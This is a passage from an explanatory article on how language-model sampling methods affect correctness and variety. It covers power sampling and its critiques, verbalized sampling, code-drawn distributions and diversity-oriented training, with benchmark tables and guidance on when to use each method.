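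Karan and Du compared this with GRPO, using versions of the same models that were reward-trained on maths problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with one final response.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
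| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (code) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Without any training, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on maths for both Qwen models. But a low temperature, which needs no extra computation, accounted for 62% to 77% of the gain on MATH-500. The GRPO model in the last row scored below its own untrained version, which makes power sampling's 60-point lead over it less impressive. That training run probably went wrong, at least for code.

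Power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. As Karan and Du allowed more attempts per maths problem, the share of problems solved at least once kept rising with power sampling but levelled off with GRPO.

The method is slow. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and each rewrite must finish before the next begins. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH-500.

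Three faster or better-aimed versions followed in 2026. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) generate trial continuations for a few candidate tokens at each step and favour tokens that lead to probable text. They report cutting the delay more than tenfold. Azizi and colleagues generate 64 responses in parallel, periodically dropping those that fit the power distribution badly and copying those that fit it well. This took only 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, because a graphics processor can handle the 64 responses together. The method still requires the computation for 64 responses, so a busy server would have less capacity for other users.

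Zhou and colleagues kept the original algorithm but changed where the rewrites start. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so rewriting from there changes only details. Their version more often starts where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, such as at the choice between two methods of proof. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 67.4% to 71.9%.

### Do these samplers hit their target?

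In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that the samplers remain far from the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. As α rises, Karan and Du's rule accepts almost only more probable text, so it reaches a probable response and gets stuck there. In Azizi and colleagues' method, a few of the 64 responses quickly gain nearly all the weight. The effective number of responses fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end all the surviving responses came from six different beginnings.

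To test whether the power distribution mattered, Talwar and colleagues tried a cruder method that generates 16 responses at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. They also trained models to match the power distribution directly, which avoids the sampling problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
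| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-n, average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Keeping the top four every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Azizi and colleagues' sampler | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Training to match the power distribution | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The crude method got within a point of the sampler on all three models. Training for the real target did best on one model and worse than the sampler on another. On the base model, this training led to very short responses, because total log-probability favours them. In the example of the 20-token and 300-token responses, the short one is about 2.5 times as probable, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to 38. The samplers avoid this problem only because they don't sample accurately from the target distribution.

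The critique is convincing about why the samplers work, but it doesn't show that ordinary best-of-n is as good. In the table, ordinary best-of-n trails the sampler by about three points on two of the three models. Zhou and colleagues' method scored higher than low-temperature best-of-n in five of six comparisons, even though they gave best-of-n at least as many tokens. The crude method also did 1.5 to 3.2 points worse than the sampler on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Selecting probable text as the model writes seems to help on maths, whatever distribution results.

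The claim about variety also needs qualifying. Azizi and colleagues found that 16 separate runs solved about 98% of the maths problems at least once, compared with about 90% for GRPO. But each run starts 64 responses, so the 16 runs started 1,024 in total. Talwar and colleagues took all their attempts from a single run and found little variety among them.

All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the big gains were on base models. Azizi and colleagues' sampler raised MATH-500 scores by 21.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 4.2 for Qwen3-4B, which already had reasoning training. Larger reward-trained models may gain even less.

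### Asking for several answers at once

For jokes, stories and ideas, a simple change to the prompt can bring back some variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model to write five responses and give a probability for each. They tell it to sample either from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. The second option gives more unusual results.

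The idea comes from a theory about human raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar, easily processed text, so raters may reward a typical response over an equally good unusual one. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = true quality(y) + w log p₀(y)

where p₀ is the base model's probability, which stands for familiarity, and w is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives

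p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp(true quality(y) / β)

Among equally good responses, perfect training therefore raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + w/β. If w equals β, a joke that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

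Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters found the more typical response more helpful on average, with w estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. That is good evidence of a preference, but the more typical response may also have been clearer, even when both were equally correct. The estimates use log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they can't be substituted directly into the exponent.

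The bias is also unlikely to be the main cause of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3 70B after each stage of training, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. It fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning, and to 10.8% after preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training, which agrees with the Olmo results.

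Verbalized sampling works better than the theory behind it. After preference training, the prompt kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while an ordinary request kept under a quarter. Across the creative tasks, its outputs scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on automatic measures of variety as those from an ordinary request. In one example, an ordinary request produced three stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman called Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

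People also noticed the difference. They rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in variety came from asking for a list, since a model is unlikely to repeat a joke that is already in its context. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. Quality stayed about the same on the poem task, according to an AI judge, but smaller models wrote somewhat worse when they had to produce several responses at once.

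*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no such advantage over simply asking for many answers. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the right answers in 100 attempts when a plain prompt asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A plain request is therefore worth trying first.

### Letting a program make the random choice

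A model can describe a distribution better than it draws from it in tasks other than surveys, too. Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and tested ten kinds of prompt. When they requested one draw at a time, the average error was at least 0.43, even with step-by-step reasoning or a warning about the bias. When they requested the probabilities or a list of draws in a single prompt, the error was 0.03.

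The same pattern appears in more practical tasks. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a distribution over destinations produced about 35. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with people's in psychology experiments. The median gap was 0.11 when the model stated the distribution of answers and 0.29 when it answered ten times. Part of that difference is sampling error, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of any distribution.

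A developer can therefore ask the model once for the options and their probabilities, then have ordinary code draw from them. If the list gives Lisbon 30%, Kyoto 25% and so on, the code suggests Lisbon to about 30% of users. The model can produce the list with greedy decoding, and fixing the code's random seed makes every draw repeatable.

For cases where each simulated person needs a separate response, Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and reworded the question on each request, which cut the error against real survey results by 21%. This spreads the answers out partly by exploiting the model's sensitivity to wording, which has little to do with how people differ. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the language a model reasons in also adds variety across samples.

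### Training for variety

Developers can also change what training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how developers build training data, describes several methods from 2025. DivPO selects responses that are both good and rare as training examples. Another method gives extra weight to unusual responses, and CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise.

A simple version multiplies a story's quality by how different it is, on average, from the other stories in its group. Suppose three of four stories are near-copies with a quality of 0.8, and the fourth is different, with a quality of 0.7. If the copies have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the fourth story, each copy scores 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27 and the fourth story scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. But the fourth story would still score highest with a quality of only 0.4. Setting a minimum quality, as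 DivPO does when selecting good responses, reduces this risk.

Results so far are promising but uneven. Inverse probability scaling, for example, worked much better with some settings than others. Talwar and colleagues found that training towards a mild power distribution, with an exponent of 1.5, raised the share of maths problems solved at least once in many attempts, but that higher exponents reduced it.

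A model's answers can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. The result depends on the model and the dataset.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Suitable tasks | What it improves |
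|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | n responses | Maths and other questions with short final answers | Correctness, if the right answer is the most common |
| Best-of-n | n responses and n scores | Code with tests, or any task with a good scorer | Correctness, as far as the scorer is right |
| Minimum Bayes risk | n responses and up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons | Translation and summaries | Correctness, if most samples are roughly right |
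| Power sampling | About 9 times the tokens, or 64 parallel responses | Maths and code with small open models | Correctness, with variety between separate runs |
| Verbalized sampling | One longer response | Stories, ideas and survey estimates | Variety |
| Training for variety | A training run | Creative writing and searches for many solutions | Variety, with mixed results |
| Fixed seeds and repeatable arithmetic | 18% to 60% more time in the tests described earlier | Debugging and audits | Only repeatability |

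Some of these methods work well together. A company looking for a slogan could use verbalized sampling to get fifty candidates and a scorer to choose the best five. But voting needs samples that make different mistakes, so it adds little when a model's outputs vary very little.

One greedy answer is still sensible for classification, data extraction and short factual questions if the model's top choice is usually right on test examples with known answers. It also makes sense for translation, where the input leaves little room for variety. In these cases, a vote among sampled answers would mostly return the same answer but take many times the computation. Greedy decoding is a poor choice for reasoning models that tend to loop, and for creative prompts that many people will use.

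Extra samples also won't fix cases where the model prefers a wrong answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 customer emails, a vote would still get nearly all of the same 500 wrong. But the model's top choice has a probability of 0.7 on those emails, compared with 0.93 on the rest. If the service shows token probabilities, the company could keep the greedy answer whenever its probability is above 0.8 and send the other 500 emails to a person.
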